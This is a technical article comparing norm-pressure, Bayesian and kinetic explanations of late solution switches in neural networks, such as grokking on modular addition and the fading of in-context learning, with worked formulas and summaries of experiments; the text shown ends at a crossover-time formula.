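# Norm-pressure, Bayesian and kinetic explanations of late solution switches in neural networks, and how to tell them apart

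## Late solution switches and the three explanations of them

A late solution switch is a change in which of two strategies determines a neural network's outputs, occurring after the training loss is already low. Some networks first memorise their training examples and much later switch to a rule that works on new examples. Others start with a general rule and later switch to using stored facts about the training data. Researchers have proposed three explanations: pressure to keep the network's weights small, a Bayesian trade-off between fit and simplicity, and differences in how fast the network learns each strategy. These explanations often predict the same training curves, so the curves alone may not show which are right.

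### Loss, gradient descent and weight decay

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples, and training changes the weights to lower the loss. At each training step, gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves the weights a little in that direction. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move, $t$ counts training time in steps, and $n$ is the number of training examples.

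The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, a single number for how large the weights are overall. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever the gradient is doing. Writing $w$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay, one step is

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t).$$

Plain gradient descent takes exactly the same step if we replace the shrinking with an L2 penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, added to the loss. The two methods differ under optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that no longer affects the original loss shrinks by half in about 693 steps.

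A network can reach a low training loss with either a memorising or a generalising solution. A memorising solution relies on stored facts about the training tasks or items, while a generalising solution also works on new ones. Experimenters tell them apart by measuring the loss on held-out tasks or items.

### From memorising to generalising

The best-known switch of this kind is grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training set perfectly. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind current language models. They trained the network on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the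 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing, and trained for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set) with the values of $\eta$ and $\lambda$ just mentioned.

Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues analysed the trained network and found that it turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds by rotating. They then looked for this mechanism in earlier snapshots of the network. Until about epoch 1,400 the network only memorised. The mechanism formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the test loss stayed flat. The remains of the memorised answers disappeared between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, and the test loss fell only then. So the jump in test accuracy came late in the switch, thousands of epochs after the generalising solution began to form.

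### From generalising to memorising

The opposite switch is easiest to see in a regression problem that Raventós and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each task is a vector $\beta$. The experimenter draws $M$ such vectors from a Gaussian distribution before training and keeps them fixed. Each training sequence uses one of these vectors and contains inputs $x_i$ with noisy answers $y_i = \beta^\top x_i + \text{noise}$. To predict the answer for a new input, the network has to work out $\beta$ from the examples in the sequence. The number of tasks, $M$, is called the task diversity.

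Two ideal predictors exist for this problem, and both are Bayesian. A Bayesian predictor begins with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any data, and updates it to a posterior, the probability once the data are in. If the prior is the Gaussian from which the tasks came, the best estimate of $\beta$ is ridge regression,

$$\hat\beta_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

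where the rows of $X$ are the inputs in the sequence, $y$ lists their answers and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the prior allows only the $M$ training tasks, the best estimate is an average of those tasks, weighted by how well each fits the sequence:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m \beta_m, \qquad p_m \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - \beta_m^\top x_i)^2\Big).$$

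The second predictor is known as dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. Suppose the problem is one-dimensional, with two training tasks of slopes 1 and −1, and $\sigma^2 = 0.125$. Given the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$, dMMSE estimates the slope at almost exactly 1 and ridge at 0.89, so dMMSE, the memorising predictor, is closer to the true slope on a training task. If the example is instead $x = 1$, $y = 3$, from a new task with slope 3, ridge estimates 2.67 and dMMSE still estimates 1.

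For any finite $M$, then, dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge regression. Yet Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) document in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that, at intermediate task diversity, the transformer first behaves like ridge regression and only later like dMMSE. Ridge is a transient solution here, meaning that it appears during training, governs behaviour for a while and then fades.

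Much of the work on this direction distinguishes in-context learning (ICL), which uses examples in the input to answer a query without changing the weights, from in-weights learning (IWL), which uses item-label associations stored in the weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that ICL gave way to IWL. They told the two apart with two kinds of test sequence. One kind gave the image classes random new labels, so that only the examples in the input could help. The other left the queried class out of the examples, so that only stored labels could help. The regression predictors both use the examples in the sequence, so this distinction does not separate them. They differ in whether a stored list of tasks limits the answer.

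Singh and colleagues call the fading of ICL in a sense the opposite of grokking. That is right as a description of behaviour, but the two switches raise different questions. In grokking, both solutions fit the training set almost perfectly, so the training loss does little to explain why the network leaves the first one. In the regression task, the later solution has the lower training loss, so the puzzle is why the network passed through the earlier one at all.

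### Three explanations

On the norm-pressure explanation, a switch happens because the later solution reaches a given loss with smaller weights. Once the training loss is close to zero, its gradient is small, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights at the same rate. This moves the network from the solution that needs large weights to the one that needs small ones. Nanda and colleagues explain the last phase of their grokking runs this way. The explanation is strongest on why the first solution fades, but it does not by itself explain why the solution with larger weights came first.

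The Bayesian explanation treats the two solutions as rival hypotheses about the training data. A preference for simple solutions plays the part of the prior, and every further training example shifts the balance towards the solution that predicts better. For a switch from generalising to memorising, the posterior odds, that is, the ratio of the two probabilities after the data, follow

$$\log\frac{P(\text{mem}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{gen}\mid\text{data})} = \log\frac{P(\text{mem})}{P(\text{gen})} + n\,\Delta L,$$

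where $\Delta L$ is the average amount per example by which the memorising solution's loss is lower, with loss measured as negative log-probability. Suppose the prior favours the generalising solution by a million to one and each example multiplies the odds by 1.01 in favour of memorising. The odds are even after about 1,390 examples, and after twice as many they stand at a million to one the other way. Carroll and colleagues defend one version of this account, and Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, another. Neither group supposes that gradient descent literally computes a posterior, only that training behaves in some respects as if it did. What this explanation handles best is why a solution with the higher training loss appears in the first place: it is the simpler one, and early on the data are too few to outweigh that.

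(There are two levels of Bayesian inference here. Ridge and dMMSE each infer a task from one sequence. The Bayesian explanation is about the choice between ridge and dMMSE over the whole of training.)

In the kinetic explanation, the order and timing of the solutions follow from how fast the network learns each one and how learning one slows the other. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, worked this out for a small transformer in which one part memorises labels and another copies them from the input. As the memorising part reduces the error, less error remains to drive learning in the copying part, so the two compete even though neither acts on the other directly. The explanation is strongest on when a solution appears and which comes first, but it needs a further premise about which solution wins in the long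 run. Nguyen and Reddy take that premise from an L2 penalty, which eventually weakens the copying part. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) instead describes ICL as the faster strategy, with training biased in the long run towards a different one.

The explanations can be combined, and published accounts do combine them. For example, learning speeds might determine which solution the network learns first, and weight decay might drive the second half of the same switch.

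### The signatures they share

Three patterns turn up again and again in experiments on late switches, and each explanation has a way of producing them.

**Non-monotone loss on new tasks.** When a network moves from generalising to memorising, its training loss keeps falling while its loss on new tasks first falls and then rises. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) reports this pattern in a network that learns only how to weight a fixed set of random features. On the regression task above, the network's error on new tasks fell between roughly 100,000 and a million training samples and rose again after about ten million. In grokking, by contrast, test loss stays high for a long time and then drops.

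Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far a transformer's outputs are from those of two ideal predictors. They combined the two distances into one number, which is 0 when the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 when it matches the memorising one. This number follows an S-curve when plotted against a suitably rescaled training time, staying nearly flat, then rising or falling steeply, then flattening again. The crossover time is when the number passes one half, so that generalising and memorising have equal weight in the network's behaviour.

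**Dependence on task diversity.** A network memorises when it has few training tasks and generalises when it has many. In between, it may generalise for a while and then memorise. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) saw all three outcomes in one two-layer transformer as they varied the number of Markov chains (random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one) that generated its training data. Turnbull and Simon's fixed-feature network behaved like the memorising predictor with up to 4 regression tasks, then moved closer to the generalising predictor as the number of tasks rose to about 64. In modular addition, the number of distinct pairs in the training set plays the same role. Nanda and colleagues report that with enough pairs, the training and test losses fall together, without the delay that defines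 grokking.

### Three grades of observational equivalence

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same values for everything measured in a given class of experiments. The strength of this claim depends on the class, and in disputes about late switches the term can mean three quite different things.

The weakest evidence is agreement on qualitative signatures. Both explanations predict a dip and a rise, an S-curve and an effect of task diversity, but some of these signatures can arise without competing circuits. Turnbull and Simon obtain a dip, a rise and a diversity effect without them. In their analysis, the generalising solution is roughly an unfinished version of the memorising one, so a learner that picks up simple components first will pass through it on the way to memorising. Even within a single network, the effect of task diversity can have two causes.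 Gibson and colleagues find two diversity thresholds. They attribute the lower one, above which the network generalises before it memorises, to a race between circuits. They attribute the upper one, above which the network never goes on to memorise, to a limit on how many chains it can represent.

Agreement on fitted curves is stronger. Here both explanations, once someone has chosen their free constants, trace the same numbers over training. Suppose each step brings $m$ fresh examples, so that $n = mt$, and write $C$ for the logarithm of the prior odds in favour of the first solution. The Bayesian formula above then gives the second solution a share of

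$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,C - m\,\Delta L\,t}}.$$

Now forget about priors and suppose that the two strategies simply grow in strength, as $A e^{at}$ and $B e^{bt}$, with $b$ larger than $a$. The second strategy's share of the total is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (A/B)\,e^{-(b-a)t}}.$$

With $C = \log(A/B)$ and $m\,\Delta L = b - a$, the two curves are identical, so no measurement of the share during that run, however precise, could distinguish the two readings.

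The two readings still predict different results if someone changes the run. If an experimenter makes the second strategy's starting strength $B$ ten times larger, the growth reading predicts that the crossover comes $\log(10)/(b-a)$ steps earlier. The Bayesian reading predicts no shift unless the prior depends on the starting weights, and anyone who defends that exception has to explain the dependence. Such an intervention can therefore separate explanations that fit the undisturbed curve equally well. Other candidate interventions are changing $\lambda$ or $\eta$, holding the weight norm fixed during training, and altering the data.

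The test works only if an explanation's constants can't be refitted after the intervention, because an explanation that can refit them each time can fit almost any result. When Wurgaft and colleagues made one part of their transformer wider, memorisation increased, and their model matched the change with a lower fitted penalty on complexity. This is a useful description of the effect of width, but to predict that effect, the model would have needed a rule that gave the new penalty in advance.

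In the third and strongest sense, two explanations are equivalent if they agree under every intervention, with their constants either fixed or changing by a rule stated beforehand. No experiment could then tell them apart, so they would be the same theory in different terms, and convenience would be the only reason to prefer one. A finite set of experiments can never establish this equivalence, but a single intervention on which the predictions differ is enough to rule it out.

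## The norm-pressure explanation

The norm-pressure explanation treats a late switch as the slow second half of an ordinary minimisation. It rests on three premises:

1. Training minimises the loss plus a penalty on the weights, $L(w) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$.
2. Once the loss is close to zero, the penalty drives almost all further movement of the weights.
3. Solutions that reach the same loss can differ in the norm they need to reach it.

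If all three hold, the cheapest solution, meaning the one with the smallest norm, should win in the end.

Nanda and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so the first premise is only approximately true of their networks.

The second premise needs more defence because the loss still affects the weights when it is small. If decay shrinks the weights and spoils the fit, the loss gradient grows again and restores the fit. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, showed why the penalty still determines where the weights go. The analysis assumes gradient descent with infinitely small steps on a smooth network with enough weights to memorise its data. The sum of loss and penalty can then never rise, so if training starts from weights $w_0$ that have zero loss, the loss can never exceed $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_0\rVert^2$, which is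 tiny when $\lambda$ is tiny. Musat also proved that, near the set of zero-loss weights, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to that set. The gradient therefore keeps the weights close to the set, and only decay moves them along it. In the limit of very weak decay, the weights move along the set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. In small networks trained on modular addition, Musat found that the actual updates matched this direction best during the grokking stage.

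The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches the lowest-norm solution. The weights can stop at a point where every small move along the set increases the norm, even if a solution with a much lower norm exists elsewhere.

### A model with two weights

Musat illustrates the argument with the model $\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, trained on the single case 1 + 1 = 2 from the starting weights $(-1, 1)$. The loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, so any weights that sum to 2 fit perfectly. The gradient of the loss is the same for both weights, so it changes their sum but not their difference. Fitting therefore raises each weight by about 1, to about $(0, 2)$, with a squared norm of 4. These weights fit the training case but give 10 for 3 + 5.

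Decay does act on the difference. Writing $d = w_2 - w_1$, each step of gradient descent multiplies $d$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, while the loss keeps the sum near 2. Counting steps from the end of fitting, the weights follow

$$w \approx \left(1 - \tfrac{d}{2},\; 1 + \tfrac{d}{2}\right), \qquad d = 2(1-\eta\lambda)^t, \qquad \lVert w\rVert^2 \approx 2 + \tfrac{d^2}{2}.$$

As $d$ shrinks, the weights move towards $(1, 1)$, where the squared norm is 2 and the model adds correctly. On test pairs drawn from a standard Gaussian, the model's mean squared error along this path is $d^2/2$, which is also the amount by which the squared norm exceeds 2.

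With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the error in the sum shrinks by about 41% per step and the difference by only 1%. Fitting takes about ten steps, but the difference takes 69 steps to halve. The weights settle at about 0.976 each because the penalty keeps them slightly below 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they settle at 0.998, but the difference takes 693 steps to halve.

The model ends with the right rule because addition happens to be the rule with the smallest weights. The training case also fits the rule "double the second number", for which $(0, 2)$ would be correct. If that were the right rule, decay would still move the weights to $(1, 1)$, replacing a correct solution with a wrong one.

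### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why a general rule should usually have smaller weights than a set of stored answers. It describes a network as a collection of circuits, internal mechanisms that turn an input into logits. Logits are the scores for the possible answers before the network converts them into probabilities. Even when the network answers every training example correctly, larger logits for the correct answers lower the loss further, but they need larger weights. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller norm.

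A general rule needs no extra weight as the number of training examples, $n$, grows, because it already answers new examples correctly. A memorising circuit will usually get a new example wrong until it stores the answer, so its norm grows with $n$. With only a handful of examples, storing the answers probably takes a smaller norm than building a rule. At some larger $n$ the two norms are equal, and Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size. If a rule had a squared norm of 1,000 and each stored answer added 0.5 to the memorising circuit's, the critical size would be 2,000 examples. Decay favours the rule above this size and memorising below it, so a network that has grokked should return to memorising if training continues on few enough examples. Changing $\lambda$ should not move the critical size, because $\lambda$ multiplies both squared norms equally.

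They measured the norms on addition modulo 113. To obtain networks that only memorise, they trained on random answers, which no rule can predict. To obtain networks that only generalise, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the logits' norm came from the rotation mechanism. At a fixed logit size, the norm rose with $n$ in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the generalising ones. This is good evidence for the third premise, but a network that memorises true sums might exploit some regularity in them and store them with a smaller norm than random answers require. The norms also varied a lot with the random starting weights, and at the extremes memorising was more efficient than generalising.

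Near the critical size, neither circuit has a clear advantage. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and at least six finished with middling test accuracy, 83% in one case. Many others hovered at a middling level for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. The theory allowed for such mixtures without requiring them. Whether a mixture is stable depends on how fast a circuit's output grows with its weights. In a $k$-layer network with ReLU units and no biases, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the outputs by $c^k$. Let $S$ be the squared norm a circuit needs for a logit of 1, so that it needs $S z^{2/k}$ for a logit of $z$. If the circuits use separate weights and the generalising one supplies $g$ of the total, the combined squared norm is

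$$S_{\text{gen}}\, g^{2/k} + S_{\text{mem}}\,(z-g)^{2/k}.$$

For $k = 1$, the norm is smallest when both circuits contribute, and a generalising circuit with a quarter of the memorising circuit's $S$ supplies 80% of the logit. For $k = 2$, the circuit with the lower $S$ should supply all of it. For $k$ above 2, the norm is still smallest when that circuit acts alone, but a network that only memorises would have to pass through mixtures with a larger norm to get there, and it may get stuck.

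One result of Nanda and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a critical size that does not depend on $\lambda$. On addition modulo 53, which has only 2,809 possible pairs, their networks never generalised with $\lambda = 1$ but did with $\lambda = 5$. They suggest that the memorising solution is much smaller here, so only stronger decay can favour the general one. According to the efficiency argument, stronger decay cannot change which circuit is more efficient, only how quickly the network moves towards it. The result would still fit this argument if the networks with $\lambda = 1$ just needed longer training.

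To explain why memorising comes first, Varma and colleagues separately assume that the network learns the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one. When they gave both circuits the same learning speed in a simulation, the test loss fell immediately and there was no grokking.

### The opposite switch

For a generalising solution to fade through norm pressure alone, the memorising solution has to reach the same loss with smaller weights. Nguyen and Reddy come close to proposing this. In their model, a single number $s$ sets the strength of the part that copies labels from the input. Once this part has formed, training minimises approximately

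$$c\,e^{-s} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}s^2,$$

where $c$ is roughly the loss that would remain if the memorising part worked alone. The minimum is where $s e^s = c/\lambda$. While $c$ is 1,000 times $\lambda$, $s$ is about 5.2. As the network memorises more labels, $c$ falls, and by the time it equals $\lambda$, $s$ is down to 0.57. In-context learning (ICL) fades because the copying part still incurs a penalty but has little loss left to remove.

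This is norm pressure, but it does not show that memorising needs smaller weights. To reproduce the fading in this model, Nguyen and Reddy set the weight decay to $10^{-3}$ on the copying part and $10^{-10}$ on the memorising part, so stored labels add almost nothing to the penalty, whatever their norm. In their one-layer transformer, too, ICL faded only when the penalty was heavier on the attention part. With unequal penalties, training minimises a weighted norm, and the experimenter's choice of penalties partly determines which solution has the lower weighted norm.

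Singh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the ICL circuit has the lower norm. In their transformers, ICL faded with no L2 penalty at all. With a moderate penalty it persisted, and in-weights learning (IWL) faded instead. They inferred the lower norm from this effect rather than from a comparison of measured norms, but another of their experiments supports it. Applying the penalty only to the attention layers did not stop ICL from fading, while applying it to the MLP layers, where earlier work had located stored facts, made ICL fade less. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains why ICL persisted, since ICL is a general rule and the penalty should therefore preserve it when the dataset is large enough.

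It is doubtful in any case that memorising needs a smaller weight norm, because it has so much to store. Singh and colleagues' default dataset had 1,600 classes with 20 images each, and IWL has to store a label for every class, while the rule "find the matching image and copy its label" is the same for any number of classes. In the regression task, the memorising predictor needs all $M$ task vectors. If each has $D$ entries from a standard Gaussian, a weight matrix that holds them at full size has a squared norm of about $MD$, or 512 for 64 tasks in eight dimensions. A network could store smaller entries and amplify them in the next layer, but the total would still grow with $M$. Ridge regression stores none of these vectors. Memorising may well need a smaller norm when $M$ is very small, but the late switch occurs at intermediate $M$.

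Turnbull and Simon's analysis gives a second reason for doubt. They split the memorising solution into polynomial components and find that keeping only the components up to degree three roughly gives the generalising solution. For models with fixed features, like theirs, a standard formula gives the squared norm of a solution as $\sum_i v_i^2/\mu_i$, where $v_i$ is the amount of component $i$ and $\mu_i > 0$ measures how easily the features express it. Every extra component adds to this sum. So, to the extent that the generalising solution is a truncation of the memorising one, the memorising solution has the larger norm, yet the model still moves towards it as the data accumulate.

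A network can still switch to the costlier solution, because the memorising predictor's loss is lower by $\Delta L$ per example. The sum of loss and penalty favours memorising whenever

$$\Delta L > \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2 - \lVert w_{\text{gen}}\rVert^2\right).$$

The inequality also has a Bayesian reading if the penalty represents a Gaussian prior over the weights. Suppose the squared norms differ by 200 and $\Delta L$ is 0.01. Memorising then has the lower penalised loss when $\lambda$ is below $10^{-4}$, and the generalising solution has the lower one when $\lambda$ is above it. In this case the difference in loss drives the switch to memorising, and norm pressure opposes it. Singh and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in their task, where both strategies can give the right answers. Attention never matches a query to an example perfectly,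 so copying leaves a small loss that stored labels can avoid.

### What the explanation predicts

The norm-pressure explanation predicts that the weight norm falls before the switch, that stronger weight decay makes the switch happen earlier, and that the switch does not happen without weight decay.

In grokking, the norm starts to fall before the switch. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the sum of squared weights fell smoothly while the rotation mechanism was forming, and then sharply as the memorised answers disappeared. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, saw the same order on handwritten digits and on modular addition, although the norm and the test accuracy did not change together. They argue that a falling norm is sufficient for grokking but not necessary. However, their proof concerns the norm combined with the sharpness of the loss (how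 strongly it curves around the solution), so a falling norm is sufficient only if the sharpness does not rise enough to cancel its effect. The order of events fits norm pressure, but the norm could also fall as a side effect of a switch that had another cause.

The two-weight model predicts that doubling a small weight decay $\lambda$ halves the delay. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that weaker decay led to slower grokking. The prediction can hold only while the network can still fit its data. In *NeuralGrok* (2025), raising the decay from 0.001 to 0.01 in standard training left the network unable even to memorise the training data on any of the four tasks.

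Without decay, the difference between the two weights never changes, so the model stays at $(0, 2)$. Nanda and colleagues' networks also failed to grok without decay or some other regularisation. However, other researchers have seen grokking without decay, so Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They speculate that gradient descent itself also favours the general circuit, adding to the effect of decay. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes a two-layer network that learned modular addition without decay, but it was trained on 80% of the pairs. Nanda and colleagues saw no delay when training on 60% or more, so this result may not involve a late switch. The explanation fails more clearly for switches in the opposite direction, since Singh and colleagues' transformers lost ICL with $\lambda = 0$.

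## The Bayesian explanation

The Bayesian explanation works best for switches from generalising to memorising, which the norm-pressure explanation accounts for least well. Two versions of the Bayesian explanation measure a solution's complexity differently. Carroll and colleagues use the shape of the loss around the solution, and Wurgaft and colleagues use the length of a computer program.

### Free energy and the learning coefficient

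In the basic formula for the posterior odds, the initial preference for the simpler solution is a fixed number that someone has to supply. Singular learning theory derives most of this preference from the loss. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models such as neural networks, in which many different weights can give the same outputs.

After $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner gives each setting $w$ of the weights a probability density proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL(w)}$, where $\varphi$ is the prior and $L$ is the average loss per example. Adding this up over a region $W$ around a solution $w^*$ gives the region's total, and the negative logarithm of the total is its free energy:

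$$Z_n = \int_W e^{-nL(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw, \qquad F_n = -\log Z_n.$$

A region with lower free energy has a higher probability, and the log odds between two regions are the difference between their free energies.

Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ add almost nothing to the integral. So $Z_n$ is roughly $e^{-nL(w^*)}$ times the volume of the weights whose loss is within $1/n$ of the minimum. Near a solution, the volume of weights within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum loss shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\kappa}$, and the exponent $\kappa$ is the local learning coefficient. (Most papers write it as $\lambda$, which would clash with weight decay.) With $\varepsilon = 1/n$ the volume is about $n^{-\kappa}$, and so

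$$F_n \approx n\,L(w^*) + \kappa \log n.$$

If a model has one weight and its loss rises as $w^2$, the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum when $|w| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The width of this range scales as $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\kappa = 1/2$. With $d$ such weights, $\kappa = d/2$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\kappa$, and one whose loss rises only as $w^4$ adds 1/4. So $\kappa$ is half of an effective number of weights, in which a weight counts for less if its value can be less precise. It does not depend on how large the weights are, so it can rank two solutions differently than their norms do.

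Suppose the generalising solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, and the memorising solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50. The log odds in favour of memorising are then

$$0.01\,n - 40\log n.$$

At $n = 10{,}000$ the log odds of memorising are $100 - 368 = -268$, so the generalising solution has nearly all the probability. The odds are even near $n = 43{,}000$, and at $n = 100{,}000$ the log odds are $1{,}000 - 461 = 539$ in favour of memorising. The change is abrupt, with the memorising solution's share of the probability rising from 1% to 99% within about 1,000 examples around the crossover.

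The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$, including the prior's contribution, but these can matter at realistic sample sizes. In this example, an extra constant of 100 in favour of generalising would delay the switch from about 43,000 examples to about 54,000.

If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the smaller coefficient has the lower free energy at every $n$ for which the formula holds, so a Bayesian learner would have no reason to begin with the complex one. This is a problem for explaining grokking, where the network memorises first. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off does not cover switches that reduce complexity, and suggest that the omitted terms might. So far, the explanation applies mainly to switches that increase complexity.

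### Transient ridge regression

Carroll and colleagues tested the trade-off on the regression task, where the generalising predictor is ridge regression and the memorising one is dMMSE. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on sequences of 16 examples in eight dimensions. The task diversity $M$ ranged from 1 to $2^{15}$, and another network received a new task in every sequence. All the networks started from the same weights, and each task set contained all the smaller ones, so the sets had one task in common. Training lasted 150,000 steps, each on a fresh batch of 1,024 sequences. They used no weight decay, so an explicit penalty on the norm cannot have caused the switches.

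The networks with up to 128 tasks ended close to dMMSE, those with 182 and 256 ended between dMMSE and ridge, and those with 362 or more ended close to ridge. Ridge was transient from 16 to 128 tasks. The loss on new tasks fell towards the level of ridge regression and then rose to that of dMMSE. The loss was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, at step 9,200 with 64 and at step 14,700 with 128.

They also looked for the main directions in which the networks' outputs varied over training, without using either predictor to find them. The second-largest direction matched the difference between ridge and dMMSE, and the trajectories of networks with intermediate task diversity bent towards ridge on their way to dMMSE. Random drift can produce similar bends in this kind of analysis, but Carroll and colleagues trust the pattern because the loss on new tasks changed direction at the same points.

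The free energy formula accounts for the three outcomes if, as $M$ grows, the loss advantage of dMMSE shrinks and its learning coefficient rises. The advantage should shrink because a long list of Gaussian tasks resembles the Gaussian itself, and the coefficient should rise because there is more to store. With few tasks, dMMSE is then more accurate and simpler than ridge, so the network learns it directly. With an intermediate number, dMMSE is more accurate but more complex, so the network learns ridge first. With many tasks, the advantage is so small that the switch would need far more data.

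To estimate the coefficients, Carroll and colleagues ran a noisy version of gradient descent near the trained weights and recorded the average rise in loss. A small rise means that many nearby weights work almost as well, so the coefficient is low. In networks that had learned dMMSE, the estimate rose with $M$ and passed the estimate for ridge at about the task diversity where ridge began to appear as a transient solution. The Bayesian explanation requires this order, and the estimates could have contradicted it.

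The estimates only partly support this explanation, though. Above 32 tasks the estimates stopped rising, perhaps because the networks approximated dMMSE incompletely. If the plateau is real, the shrinking loss advantage alone has to explain why the delay grows from 32 to 128 tasks. The estimate for ridge came from networks that ended at ridge, since nobody can isolate the transient ridge solution of a network that later left it. When Carroll and colleagues tracked the coefficient during training, it jumped near the turning point for some of the smaller intermediate values of $M$, as expected. For larger values the jump was faint or absent, and a general decline in the coefficient across all the networks may have hidden it.

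The Bayesian explanation predicts that, with enough data, networks should always end up at dMMSE, because it has the lower loss at any finite $M$. This prediction appears to fail, since the networks with 362 or more tasks never left ridge. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the network's ability to change, and training not following the Bayesian rule here, but they reach no conclusion.

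### A model with three fitted constants

Wurgaft and colleagues turned the trade-off into a quantitative model of a transformer's outputs. They write the log posterior odds in favour of memorising as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{mem}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{gen}\mid\text{data})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps. $\Delta L$ is the difference in average loss between the two ideal predictors on training sequences, so calculating it does not require a transformer.

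The second term is the prior. A predictor has prior probability proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$, where $K$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. The exponent $\beta$ adjusts for the difference between a predictor's program length and its difficulty for a transformer. $\Delta K^\beta$ is shorthand for $\log 2\,(K_{\text{mem}}^\beta - K_{\text{gen}}^\beta)$.

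No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compression. They removed comments and spare spaces from each predictor's Python code, added any stored numbers the predictor uses, and compressed the bundle with four standard programs. Their estimate of $K$ is the smallest compressed size. For the memorising predictor, the bundle includes the table of all training tasks, so $K_{\text{mem}}$ grows with $M$, while $K_{\text{gen}}$ does not.

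In the first term, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ is an effective number of examples, used because a network takes in only part of the evidence that an ideal learner would get from each example. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss exceeds its final value by $A/N^\alpha$. They sum this excess over training and divide by the loss that an ideal learner would remove in one update, which gives a result proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$. The derivation is loose because it sums the excess loss that remains rather than the loss removed, so it is safer to treat $\alpha$ as a fitted measure of how slowly evidence builds up. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a hundred times as much training would supply ten times as much evidence.

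The predicted output is an average of the two ideal predictors, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues compared this average with transformers' predictions on three kinds of task: regression, classification of items with stored labels, and "balls and urns", where the network sees draws from an urn and predicts the next one. For each configuration, they trained networks at 11 task diversities from 4 to 4,096. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformers' predictions at 80% of the combinations of $M$ and $N$ and kept the rest for testing.

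The fits were very good over 72 configurations, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification, and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for balls and urns. Removing any of the three constants made the fit worse. Without $\alpha$, for example, the model memorised much too fast.

Three constants can cover 11 training runs, which is impressive because the effect of task diversity comes entirely from $\Delta L$ and $K$, which were fixed before the fitting. But the test combinations lie on the same grid as the fitted ones, so success on them is mostly interpolation. The model also applies only after an initial stretch of training, once a mixture of the two predictors describes the network well. The measure of complexity failed in three classification configurations. The transformers memorised when there were few items, although the two programs compressed to about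 the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising program by five there, which repaired most of the fit but had no independent justification.

### Crossover time, width and learning rate

Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover time,

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K^\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

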